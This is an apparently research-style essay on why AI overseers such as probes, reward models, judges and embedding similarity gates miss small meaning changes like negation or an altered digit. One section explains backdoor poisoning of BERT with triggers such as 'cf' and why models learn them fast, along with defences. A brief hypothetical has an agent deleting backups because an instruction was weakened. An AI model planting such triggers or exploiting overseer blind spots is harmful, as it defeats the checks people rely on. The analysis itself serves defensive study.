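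The parts of a target that the kernel can't express act like random errors in the labels. According to Canatar and colleagues, adding examples can then increase the overall error for a while. If a frozen representation doesn't combine "not" with the verb, adding negated instructions to the training data might therefore make a linear read-out's other verdicts less accurate without teaching it negation.

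A small network on top of the representation could learn to compute the missing product of "not" and the verb, but it might need many examples. When data are spread evenly in D dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, learning patterns of degree k takes roughly D^k / k! examples. The product of two coordinates has degree 2, so learning it would take about 8.4 million examples with D = 4,096, but about 1,250 if the representations varied evenly in only 50 dimensions. The way the training texts are spread can therefore matter as much as the design of the read-out.

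It may not matter much whether the representation changes abruptly with its input. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, which applies the same theory to groups of neurons, concludes that learning from few examples depends on the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues and their alignment with the task. Codes that aren't differentiable can generalise well if they are aligned with the task, so an abrupt jump between "delete" and "do not delete" in the representation is not in itself an obstacle to learning.

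### A linear read-out on frozen features

For a probe, or any other linear read-out on frozen layers, the representation fixes the kernel before training starts. The eigenfunctions correspond to the main directions in which the training texts' representations vary, and each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the representation along its direction. If the topic and length of a text account for most of this variation, the read-out will first learn verdicts that depend on topic and length.

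What this overseer learns during training therefore depends on representation space at its original scale. If the developer instead solves for the best w directly, and has more training texts than coordinates, small directions no longer cause a delay, and the result depends on the separation between the classes. Stopping early, or penalising a long w, makes the scale of the representation matter again. Two probes on the same layer can therefore have different blind spots because their developers fitted them differently.

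### A fine-tuned pretrained model

When training changes every layer, ∇f(x) includes the rates of change for all the layers' weights, so the kernel is computed from much longer lists. Two instructions can have similar final-layer vectors but quite different gradients in earlier layers. The squared distances from the different layers add up, so if the final-layer vectors are 0.2 apart and the gradients in the other layers are 1 apart, the eigenvalue of the pattern that separates the pair rises from 0.01 to (0.04 + 1)/4 = 0.26. With the same step size and no other training texts, training more layers therefore never slows down the overseer's learning of the difference.

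The governing coordinates are then the gradients at the pretrained weights, if these gradients stay roughly the same during fine-tuning. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used RoBERTa, an encoder that fills in missing words, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. In most experiments, they turned each task into a blank to fill. For instance, after a film review, the model completed "It was …" with either "great" or "terrible".

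They trained a model that used only the kernel from before fine-tuning, and it consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. They then checked whether fine-tuning itself behaved as the kernel theory assumes. The tests included whether a linear approximation around the pretrained weights reproduced at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the change in the kernel stayed below a set limit. Eight tasks consistently passed, including judging whether film and customer reviews were favourable.

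The kernel description consistently failed on five tasks: identifying the type of a question, judging the polarity of short phrases, and three *entailment* tasks, which ask whether one text follows from or answers another. On the remaining task, sorting news by topic, the kernel alone did well, but fine-tuning with the common optimiser Adam didn't behave like the kernel. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompts caused the failures. The question-type prompt was little more than a colon, and some of the entailment prompts produced ungrammatical sentences. A fixed kernel can describe only small changes to the model, and a small change is enough to solve a task if the prompt makes it resemble pretraining.

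Entailment is the closest of these tasks to judging a minimal pair, because one word can turn agreement into contradiction. With 64 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 77.3% on SNLI, an entailment dataset, while the kernel reached 65.5%. On one of the film-review datasets, the two were within a point of each other. But the kernel could solve another entailment task on which the pretrained model did little better than chance. Malladi and colleagues say the pattern across entailment tasks remains a mystery.

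The failures also don't show which features changed. Usually the linear approximation failed while the kernel stayed within the limit. The linear approximation would have been exact if the gradients had been constant, so the limit was too loose to detect some of the change.

These results are more relevant to a language-model judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe" than to a reward model. A judge's task is already to fill in a blank, whereas a reward model usually has a new linear head, and the theorem by Malladi and colleagues excludes tasks that begin with a random head. When they used a classification head instead of a prompt, the kernel fell behind fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3, even though they had fitted the head beforehand and it was therefore not random. Most of their tasks used at most a few hundred examples, far fewer than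 the 160,800 comparisons in the reward dataset described earlier.

More recent theory covers the decoders that most current overseers use. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) claims to prove that the kernel of a pretrained decoder stays stable during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough. A particular reward model may or may not be wide enough.

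Developers can also keep fine-tuning close to the kernel description by penalizing movement of the weights away from their pretrained values. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, noting that earlier work often assumed this closeness without checking it. They prove a limit on how far the outputs of a model fine-tuned with the penalty can drift from those of the linear approximation. The limit grows with training time, and too strong a penalty hurts performance.

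Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report that, when the approximation is good, the kernel's eigenvalues correlate strongly with how well fine-tuning works. A developer could then estimate before training which distinctions a model will learn slowly. They tested the idea on LoRA, which saves compute by training small additions to the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. Malladi and colleagues had shown that LoRA leaves the kernel nearly unchanged if the additions are large enough. But a penalty that keeps an overseer predictable would also keep it slow to learn distinctions that have tiny eigenvalues in the pretrained kernel.

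### A model whose features change

If training changes the features substantially, the eigenvalues change too. For example, suppose one coordinate is +0.1 for the good instruction and −0.1 for the bad one, and the score is that coordinate multiplied by two weights, a and b. The weight a stands for an earlier layer that can stretch the coordinate, and b stands for the read-out. Both weights start at 1, so the scores start at ±0.1, but the correct scores are ±1.

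The eigenvalue of this pattern is 0.01(a² + b²). It starts at 0.02 and approaches 0.2 as the two weights grow. The good instruction's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 by about t = 22. If the kernel had stayed at its initial value, the score would have reached 0.9 at about t = 110. Learning speeds up because the network enlarges the coordinate as it learns to use it.

Such an overseer can therefore learn a minimal pair much sooner than we would predict from its initial kernel. But a and b grow only because the training data contain both instructions with different labels. Without this pair in the data, the network will stretch whatever other distinctions reduce its error, much as the image classifiers of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues did.

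No coordinate system chosen before training fully determines what such a model learns. The initial kernel predicts what the model learns first. The final kernel may fit the model's verdicts much better, but it's a poor basis for predicting them because they helped to shape it.

### A trigger word that a language model learns quickly

Research on *backdoor attacks* provides some direct evidence on how fast a pretrained language model learns a verdict that depends on a tiny edit. In these attacks, an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training texts and gives those texts the same label. A model trained on these data behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger.

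In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an early encoder, on sentences from film reviews (SST-2). The triggers were either rare strings such as "cf" and "mn" or the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". To measure frequency, they joined each text's token embeddings into one vector and used a method that Xu and colleagues had applied to images, which takes a weighted average over nearby examples as the low-frequency part of an output.

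They did this separately for the clean texts and the triggered ones. On the triggered texts, the low-frequency part made up nearly all of the model's output throughout training, and the high-frequency part was typically about a hundredth as large as it was on the clean texts. BERT also learned the triggered texts' label much faster than it learned to classify the clean reviews. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns the backdoor quickly because the mapping from triggered texts to their label is low-frequency.

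The labels alone guarantee this low frequency. The result is therefore less striking for the blind-spot argument than it seems, even though the trigger is a tiny edit that reverses the label of many reviews. All the triggered texts have the same label, and a weighted average of identical labels is that label, so the high-frequency part of the correct answers is exactly zero, whatever the texts say and however one measures the distance between them. The result would be the same if the attacker had chosen the texts by an arbitrary feature, such as whether they contained an odd number of commas.

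The abrupt change is between a clean review and the same review with the trigger, and the separate analyses never compare the two. Pooling the texts wouldn't entirely solve this, because inserting "cf" near the start of a review shifts every later word by one position. The joined vectors of the two versions could then be far apart even though only one token is new.

#### Why the trigger is easy to learn

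The kernel gives a more direct explanation. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data by default in their main experiments, or about 690 texts for SST-2. These texts all contain the trigger and have the same target answer, so training on any one of them should help with the rest. Clean reviews use many different words to express opinions, and they have two possible answers. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the backdoor as a "many-to-one" mapping that models learn faster than the "many-to-many" clean one.

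The logic of the trigger is also simpler than that of negation. Let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, let τ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and suppose the attacker's label is "favourable". The score s + 2τ is then positive for every triggered review and has the right sign for every clean one, so the trigger can work by adding one fixed vector to the representation. That isn't enough for "not", which has to raise some scores and lower others.

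Zhao and colleagues identified 92% to 100% of poisoned examples by clustering the gradients of individual training examples. Before clustering, they apply a cosine transform to each gradient and call the result its frequency representation. "Frequency" has another meaning here, as it refers to variation across the rows and columns of a weight matrix. The transform is a rotation, so it leaves the distances between gradients unchanged. Their success therefore suggests that triggered and clean examples are far apart in the gradients themselves, which the kernel compares.

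#### Does the defence support the frequency account?

Wu and colleagues also based a defence on their conclusion. It rescales signals inside the network to make the clean mapping easier to learn, restricts training to small low-rank additions, and steers the updates towards those from a few dozen trusted examples. On SST-2, with the rare strings as triggers, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 13%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 91% to 87%. Without the rescaling, the success rate was 25% and clean accuracy was 83%. The rescaling therefore helped, but these results don't show that it did so by changing frequencies.

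One of their own explanations counts against the frequency account. The defence worked less well when the trigger was a biblical writing style, leaving a success rate of 33%, and they suggest that this backdoor may have a higher frequency. But every text in that style also had the same label, so by their measure its correct answers have no high-frequency part either. The defence may have worked less well because a writing style shows up in many different words, so texts that share it have less in common than texts that share "cf".

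A better test would use a trigger that reverses the label, so that adding "cf" to a favourable review makes its label unfavourable, and vice versa. The labels of the triggered texts would then vary as much as those of the clean texts. If BERT still learned the trigger quickly, neither a constant label nor the simple addition of a vector could explain the speed. Such a trigger would work much as "not" does in English, except that BERT would not have learned its meaning in pretraining.

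## Negation: one word that reverses the meaning

Language models learn "not" during pretraining, whereas BERT had to learn what "cf" meant from a few hundred poisoned reviews. An overseer built on a language model may therefore receive a representation that already reflects the negation. For the overseer to give the right verdict, the negation has to change the representation, a read-out has to be able to detect the change, and the model has to use it in its answer. Most studies of negation test only one of these conditions, and their results can differ even for the same model.

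### How far a reversal moves an embedding

Many software tools compare texts with an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a single vector. If the cosine between two vectors is above a fixed threshold, the tool treats the texts as equivalent. A gate like this might remove duplicate documents, reuse a stored answer, or check that an agent's rewritten instruction kept its meaning. It is a very simple overseer whose only information is the cosine between the two vectors.

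Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited several gates of this kind. One was a "drift guard" in a production system, which raised an alarm if the cosine between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning of the original and 15 that kept it, and it raised no alarm for any of the 71. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and the cosine between the two was 0.9608.

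At that cosine, two vectors of length 1 are 0.28 apart, which is far from identical. But faithful rewrites moved the vector about as far. Cosines ran from 0.869 to 0.993 for faithful rewrites and from 0.832 to 0.9997 for meaning-breaking ones. Even with a threshold tuned on the test data, the guard's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, would have been at most 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

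The guard did worse on at least one other category than on negation. Frias scored each category by its *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a faithful rewrite has a higher cosine than a meaning-breaking one. A perfect score is 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the guard always ranks the meaning-breaking rewrite higher.

| Change to the instruction | AUROC, first set of rewrites | AUROC, second set |
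|---|---|---|
| Deleted constraint | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Changing a quantity or weakening an obligation nearly always moved the vector less than a faithful rewrite did. An overseer of agents should also catch these changes, since an agent told that it "should" keep the backups, rather than that it "must", may decide to delete them.

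### Why simple tests exaggerate the blindness

People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. Frias measured the overlap between two texts as the number of distinct tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full rewrites had about 0.06.

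A test that compares reversals with paraphrases therefore also compares short edits with long ones. An embedding model that responded only to wording would always fail it, but a model that registered negation quite well could fail too if it also responded to wording.

To separate the two effects, Frias built a set of texts in which each original has four variants. For "do not delete the backups", they might be these:

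| | Wording close to the original | Wording distant from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Do not erase the backups" | "Keep every saved copy" |
| Reversed meaning | "Delete the backups" | "Wipe every saved copy" |

"Do not erase the backups" and "delete the backups" overlap with the original by similar amounts (0.67 and 0.60), so the amount of rewording can't explain a large difference between their cosines.

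Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on two tasks: judging whether two hypotheses are the same, and judging whether a constraint survives a rewrite. When the test used only reversals worded much like the original and paraphrases worded very differently, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the others. When the wording was matched, the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.82. The two best models, bge and mxbai, scored 0.79 to 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases whose wording was equally close to the original. The drift guard's own model stayed near chance.

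When overlap was held constant, reversals moved the vector more than paraphrases did in 29 of 36 comparisons, so much of the apparent blindness came from the design of the test.

The audit is small, however. It has one author and one annotator, and each of the four cells has only 10 pairs per task. One language model generated the texts, which are all short instructions in a similar style. Even the best result, an AUROC of 0.90, has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1. The contrast between the two test designs is too large to be sampling noise, but the ranking of the models could easily change with more data.

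Wording doesn't explain everything either. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two short edits to a long sentence about research grants. Inserting "very well" after "may" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the edit that reversed the meaning moved the vector less than the one that hardly changed it. This is only one sentence and one embedding model, but it shows that a small movement isn't always an effect of the test's design.

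Matching the wording also doesn't help a deployed gate, which can't choose the texts it receives. In the audit, the best threshold for close wording differed from the best threshold for distant wording by 0.11 to 0.56, and the cosine alone doesn't determine which to apply. Frias replaced the drift guard's model with mxbai, and the guard's accuracy was below 50%. A rule that used both cosine and word overlap reached 75% on one set of rewrites but only 53% on the other, which came from a separate writing session. The rule did not carry over because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets.

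### Reading negation from the same vectors

Cosine treats all coordinates of a vector alike, but a trained read-out can give more weight to those that carry negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how much this helps. The models had to pick the true paraphrase of a sentence from three candidates that combined negations with antonyms. In such a task, "keep the backups" matches "do not delete the backups" because the antonym and the negation cancel out, so the models must compute the exclusive-or of the two.

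With plain cosine, eight recent embedding models averaged 59% accuracy, where guessing gives 33%. Cao then multiplied each coordinate by a weight estimated from 200 examples, without changing the models. Average accuracy rose to 74%, and to 75% with 1,000 examples. The vectors therefore contained information about negation that plain cosine largely did not capture.

The weights did not transfer well, though. When Cao estimated them from simple negations without antonyms, accuracy on the harder task rose by only about 2 points. An overseer trained on "do not delete" might similarly gain little on "refrain from keeping".

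The gap between distance and readability also appears outside negation. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on three models identified a speaker's persona with an AUROC about 0.2 higher than cosine comparisons of the same vectors.

#### Inside a language model

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for negation in the internal vectors of language models. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with a counterpart without the "not". At the position of the negated word, here "amphibian", a linear classifier using only two dimensions of the vector could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly by about layer 4.

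This shows that the word "not" is easy to detect, but an overseer also needs to know how "not" changes the content. Zhou and colleagues found evidence that the middle layers compute this. They took what the attention layers add to the vector at the end of the prompt and checked which words it made more likely. When the prompt contained "not" and "gas", "solid" became more likely, and when it contained "not" and "in Asia", "America" did. A language model labelled the results and found a word related to the negated concept in at least one layer for more than 80% of the prompts. This criterion is generous because the search covered the top ten words in each of about nine layers. But the count peaked at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, and disabling attention around that layer sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

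Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) showed in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* that one direction can control negation. They averaged the difference between the vectors for negated and plain sentences over 150 pairs, then added this average to the model's vectors while it translated new sentences. In six open models, adding the English direction negated the translations of 87% to 99% of plain English sentences. Subtracting it removed negation in the translations of 77% to 95% of negated sentences. Random directions typically had no effect. The English direction also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences, though the results varied more.

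The effect was not limited to the word "not". In 44 cases the models translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them. An overseer may therefore not need to learn from its own data that different wordings can express the same negation.

### Models that register "not" but answer wrongly

A model that can read the negation doesn't necessarily act on it. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, built from 162 questions, and compared the scores each model gave two possible answers, which might be "frog" and "mammal" for the amphibian prompt. The models preferred the right answer 92% to 97% of the time without "not", but only 45% to 58% of the time with it.

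Yet adding "not" shifted the models' preference towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of the pairs. Suppose a model prefers "frog" to "mammal" by 6 units when asked for an amphibian, and by 1 unit when asked for an animal that is not an amphibian. The negation has moved the preference 5 units towards "mammal", but the model still answers "frog".

A shift like this would be enough for a reward model that compares the two instructions about backups, but not for a filter that checks each one against a threshold.

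#### Late layers that favour the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words commonly associated with the prompt, such as "frog" after "amphibian". To test this, they disabled attention from one layer onwards by letting each position attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts, so these figures are probably slightly too high.

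The habit seems to form early. Across the published intermediate versions of the model OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply near the start of pretraining and then partly recovered, as one would expect if "not" is rare in the training text.

How well an overseer handles negation may depend heavily on which layer it reads. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention around layer 14 helps with negation and attention around layer 17 hurts. A probe at layer 15 or 16 would read the representation before the harmful layers act on it. A reward model with a linear head on the final layer reads it afterwards, although fine-tuning may correct those layers, and the head may still be able to read the negation.

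#### The same mechanism, but weaker

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found similar failures in more recent models. They asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which almost any city other than Madrid would answer correctly. When a model had correctly answered the question without the "not", it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time (52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5). Some of these repeated answers may not be failures to understand, since people rarely ask such questions and a model might take the "not" for a mistake. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

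Yoon and colleagues then looked inside the models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. Adding "not" moved the vector at the end of the prompt in similar directions across questions, with an average cosine of 0.85 to the mean change. Subtracting this mean direction restored the original answer in up to 49% of the cases where the model had changed it.

When the model failed, the same changes occurred but were smaller. One attention head normally helps retrieve the original answer by attending to words such as "Spain". Negation reduced its attention to those words from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. When the researchers doubled negation's effect on a selected group of neurons, the model stopped repeating its answer in about 41% of the failures.

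If failures come from a correction that is too weak, training should strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its preferences further under negation, especially where its original answer was confident. On the type of question used in training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97%. On five other benchmarks it rose from 47% to 85%, and accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. This suggests that modest training can teach a model to rely more on a signal it already has. The same experiment on a reward model would be even more informative.

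#### Translation compared with answering

Four of the models that Yoon and colleagues tested also appear in the translation experiments, where Nguyen and colleagues report that models preserve negation almost perfectly. Yet when Yoon and colleagues negated a question, these four models repeated their answer in 47% to 71% of cases. Since the models translate negation so reliably, their representations almost certainly contain it.

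A model can translate "not" as a separate word without working out what it implies, but to name a city that isn't the capital of Spain, it has to combine the negation with the rest of the question. Judging an instruction is closer to the second task, so we can't assume an overseer will match the near-perfect results from translation.

#### Judges that receive a negated question

Negation can also occur in the question a developer asks an overseer. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that judge whether a generated image matches its prompt. For a prompt that asked for "a non-wooden bench", it asked each judge either whether the bench was wooden or whether it was non-wooden. The image was the same, so any difference in judgement had to come from the wording.

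All eight judges agreed less with human annotators when the question contained the negation. Their agreement fell by between 1 and 19 points, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Even a judge with 38 billion parameters lost 17 points. A developer can avoid the problem by asking the judge whether the bench is wooden and then reversing the answer in code.

A judge may answer a negated question wrongly because it missed the "not" or because it tends to agree with whatever the prompt proposes. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), an audit of models' judgements on moral dilemmas, therefore separates models that change their stance too little under negation from models that change it too much because of this tendency to agree. Counting errors alone would not distinguish the two.

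### How a similarity score loses the word "no"

The form of the read-out makes negation hard for some overseers to use. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, turns each image into a vector v and each text into a vector t, and scores the match by the dot product v · t. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how CLIP ranked images for pairs of texts such as "a cat" and "no cat". The two rankings should be opposites, but their correlation was 0.94. When the text was negated, an image without the object outscored an image with it only 11% of the time.

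For a given image, the dot product is a linear function of the text vector, so the exclusive-or problem returns if "no" adds the same vector to every text. Adding that vector would shift the difference between a cat image's score and a dog image's score by the same amount for "no cat" and "no dog", although the two queries should shift it in opposite directions.

CLIP's text vectors only approximate this. Negation shifts the vectors for different objects in similar but not identical directions, with a cosine of 0.62. Alshehri and colleagues split each text vector into a part that depends only on the objects mentioned and a remainder that holds the effect of words such as "no". Amplifying the remainder raised accuracy on negated queries from 12% to about 66%, while swapping remainders between objects removed the useful signal. So CLIP encodes some object-specific negation, but at its normal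 strength it has almost no effect on the score.

Retraining the model while keeping the dot product did not solve the problem. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle negation or word combinations put the right image first between 9% and 19% of the time. Alshehri and colleagues were right 89% of the time with a different read-out, which estimates the probability p that the object is present and scores "no cat" as 1 − p. But this read-out gets the negation from a separate program that parses the text, so the 89% is evidence that CLIP recognises objects well. The 66% is a better measure of how much negation its text vectors contain.

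Amplification could not recover every negation. It couldn't help with "neither A nor B", because the remainder favoured images that contained the objects.

Some overseers of image generators use similarity or reward scores. Elfatairy and colleagues tested six such scores and found that none indicated whether an image met a negated requirement.

### When the encoder is at fault

Models that match text with sound recordings may have a deeper problem with negation. In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer says that a sound is absent. The models were right between 0.2% and 7.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did far better when the correct answer only listed sounds that were present.

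Kuan and Lee then examined the text vectors of five of these models. Changing "with" to "with no" before the name of a sound moved the vector only 30% as far as replacing one sound with another. Both edits are short, so the amount of rewording probably doesn't explain the difference. The models were also poor at distinguishing which of several sounds the text negated. Kuan and Lee conclude that the text encoder itself, the network that produces the text vector, doesn't represent negation properly.

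Kuan and Lee's own results show that some signal remains. Given a description "with no" rain, for instance, the models still preferred a recording with rain to an otherwise matching one without it, but the preference was only a quarter as strong as for the description "with" rain. The negation weakened the preference without reversing it, much as in the language models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Kuan and Lee measured only similarity, so a trained read-out might recover more than they found, but it couldn't identify the absent sound if the vector doesn't record it.

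Text-only encoders also differ widely. In Cao's antonym task, plain cosine scored 48% with one recent embedding model and 82% with another. Evidence from language models suggests that negation is usually present in the representation and that failures arise in how later layers or the read-out use it. Whether this is true of a particular overseer depends on its encoder, and can't be determined from how far "not" moves the vector. A developer can find out by training a read-out on pairs with matched wording and testing it on negations from a different source.

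## Numbers: one changed digit

We can write down exactly what an overseer has to compute when it checks numbers, which is hard to do for negated instructions because English has many ways to negate a verb. If a user asks an agent to pay invoice 128 and the agent pays invoice 129, the right verdict depends on a single digit.

### A circle for the last digit

If we place the numbers from 0 to 999 along a line of length 1, 128 and 129 are 0.001 apart. The answer to "does the number end in 9?" changes 199 times along this line. A linear read-out of the position can't follow these changes, because its score can only rise or fall steadily. A network whose only input is the position would have to learn a high-frequency function.

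Now place each number n at the point

(cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)),

which lies on a circle of radius 1. The last digit repeats every 10 steps and so does the point, so the thousand numbers share ten evenly spaced points, one for each digit. A single straight line can cut off any one of these points from the other nine. Going from 128 to 129 moves the point by 0.62, while going from 128 to 228 doesn't move it at all. A linear read-out with a slope of about 10.5 is enough to score numbers ending in 9 at +1 and all others at −1 or below.

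The circle makes other questions harder. "Is the payment above $500?" needs only one threshold on the number line, but it can't be answered from the circle, where 128 and 928 are the same point. Even and odd digits alternate around the circle, so no straight line separates them. Separating them takes a wave with a period of 2, which is +1 at even numbers and −1 at odd ones. A useful encoding needs several periods, as in the Fourier features that Tancik and colleagues designed for images.

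### Periodic features in pretrained models

Language models develop similar coordinates without anyone designing them. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the embedding table of GPT-2-XL, which has a single token for each number up to 520. They treated each coordinate as a function of the number and split it into waves. The waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were unusually large. (A wave with a period of 2.5 also repeats every 5 steps.) Other pretrained models had similar peaks.

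To test whether the model uses these waves, they fine-tuned it to add numbers up to 260 and then filtered waves out of its layers' outputs. Its accuracy on new sums fell from 99.7% to 27% without the fast waves and to 6% without the slow ones. Removing slow waves from the feed-forward layers left the last digit right but put the answer off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing fast waves from the attention layers led to errors smaller than 6.

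The same network trained on addition from random weights had no such peaks. It reached 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when Zhou and colleagues gave it a frozen, pretrained embedding table.

The network got the size of a sum right and the last digit wrong, as the blind-spot argument would predict if the number line were the input. But the theorems on spectral bias don't directly explain this result, because the network's embeddings started as random vectors that didn't encode the number line. Pretrained models tended to make the opposite mistake. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added wrongly, their answers were always off by a multiple of 10, so the last digit was right. Pretraining had apparently made the last digit, which is the sharper part of the problem, easier to get right than the size.

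### A peak does not make the digit readable

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that a model can have these peaks without the last digit being available to a read-out. They found the peaks in every system they examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. The peaks appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

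They then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder after division by T from its token embedding. The remainder for T = 2 gives parity, and for T = 10 it is the last digit. They scored the probes by Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

Given as a percentage, κ is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe. A transformer with about 300 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, scored 96 for parity (98% accuracy) and 85 for the last digit (86.5% accuracy). An LSTM trained on the same text stayed at chance for both, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

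A peak can coexist with chance-level probing because a peak pools evidence from all thousand numbers, whereas a probe classifies each number by itself. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 0.1 higher than average for even numbers and 0.1 lower for odd ones, plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 1. The power at period 2 is then about 11 times the power at a typical frequency, which makes a conspicuous peak, but a threshold on this coordinate distinguishes even numbers from odd ones with only 54% accuracy.

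#### The theorem

Fu and colleagues prove more generally that power at the period T is necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear probe to read the remainder. Let Φ be the total power of the embeddings at T and its harmonics, the faster waves that also repeat every T steps. If we group the N numbers by their remainder and average the embeddings in each group, the variance of these averages, summed over all coordinates, is V = Φ/N. If Φ is zero, the averages coincide, and by the theorem no linear probe can beat chance. But Φ can be as large as we like while every linear probe stays as close to chance as we like.

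The claim of necessity is slightly too strong. If the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero and Φ is zero. A threshold at zero still classifies four of the six numbers correctly, although equal averages do rule out a perfect linear probe.

For the other half, the proof uses one-dimensional embeddings of the form

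e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋,

where n mod T is the remainder and ⌊n/T⌋ counts the complete blocks of T numbers below n. The power Φ depends only on A. If B is small, numbers with the same remainder sit close together and a probe can separate the groups. If B is large, the blocks follow one another along the line and the remainders interleave.

With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10, e(n) = n, so the ordinary number line is an example. Numbers ending in 9 are on average 9 larger than numbers ending in 0, so Φ isn't zero, and multiplying every embedding by a constant can make Φ as large as we like. But a linear classifier with ten classes can divide the line into at most ten intervals, and each long interval contains almost equally many numbers ending in each digit, so the classifier's accuracy over 0 to 999 is at most 10.9%.

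#### Scatter within a group

The missing factor is the separation between groups, meaning the distance between them compared with the spread within them. On the number line, the averages for the ten digits have a variance of 8.25, while the numbers that share a digit have a variance of 83,325. On the circle, numbers that share a digit have no spread.

Let J be the ratio of variance between groups to variance within them, along the direction where this ratio is largest. Let s²ₘᵢₙ and s²ₘₐₓ be the smallest and largest variances within groups in any direction. Fu and colleagues prove that

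V / ((T − 1) · s²ₘₐₓ) ≤ J ≤ V / s²ₘᵢₙ.

The power spectrum determines V but not the directions of the scatter. In the LSTM, s²ₘₐₓ was 8,569 times s²ₘᵢₙ, so the two limits on J for the last digit differ by a factor of about 77,000. The size of the peak therefore constrains J very little. The LSTM's actual J was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input to its output, cut the variance ratio to 1,048. The LSTM's κ then rose from chance to 85 for parity and 39 for the last digit. A developer who inspected only the spectrum would have missed this improvement.

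### Training text and readable digits

To find out where the readable digit comes from, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer fixed and damaged its training data in different ways. The peaks remained after every change, but some of the changes lowered the probe scores.

| Training data | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53 |
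| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45 |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72 |
| Context cut to 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 29 |
| Each number redrawn at random by its overall frequency | Chance |

Both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby evidently help. The version with numbers from other documents kept realistic number sequences but broke their connection with the text, and lost most of the signal. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the models from the first and last rows on sums with up to nine digits, the one trained on the original text learned much faster.

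Tokenization also affected whether probes could read a number's last digit. In transformers trained only on addition, probes read it almost perfectly when the tokenizer split long numbers into three-digit pieces, because the network then had to compute each piece of the sum modulo 1,000. When each number was a single token, the probes stayed near chance.

Larger pretrained models do well on these tests. In eight models, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, parity and the last digit could be read almost perfectly from the embeddings of single-token numbers. Accuracy for the remainder after division by 7, which is needed to work out the day of the week, was at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84.

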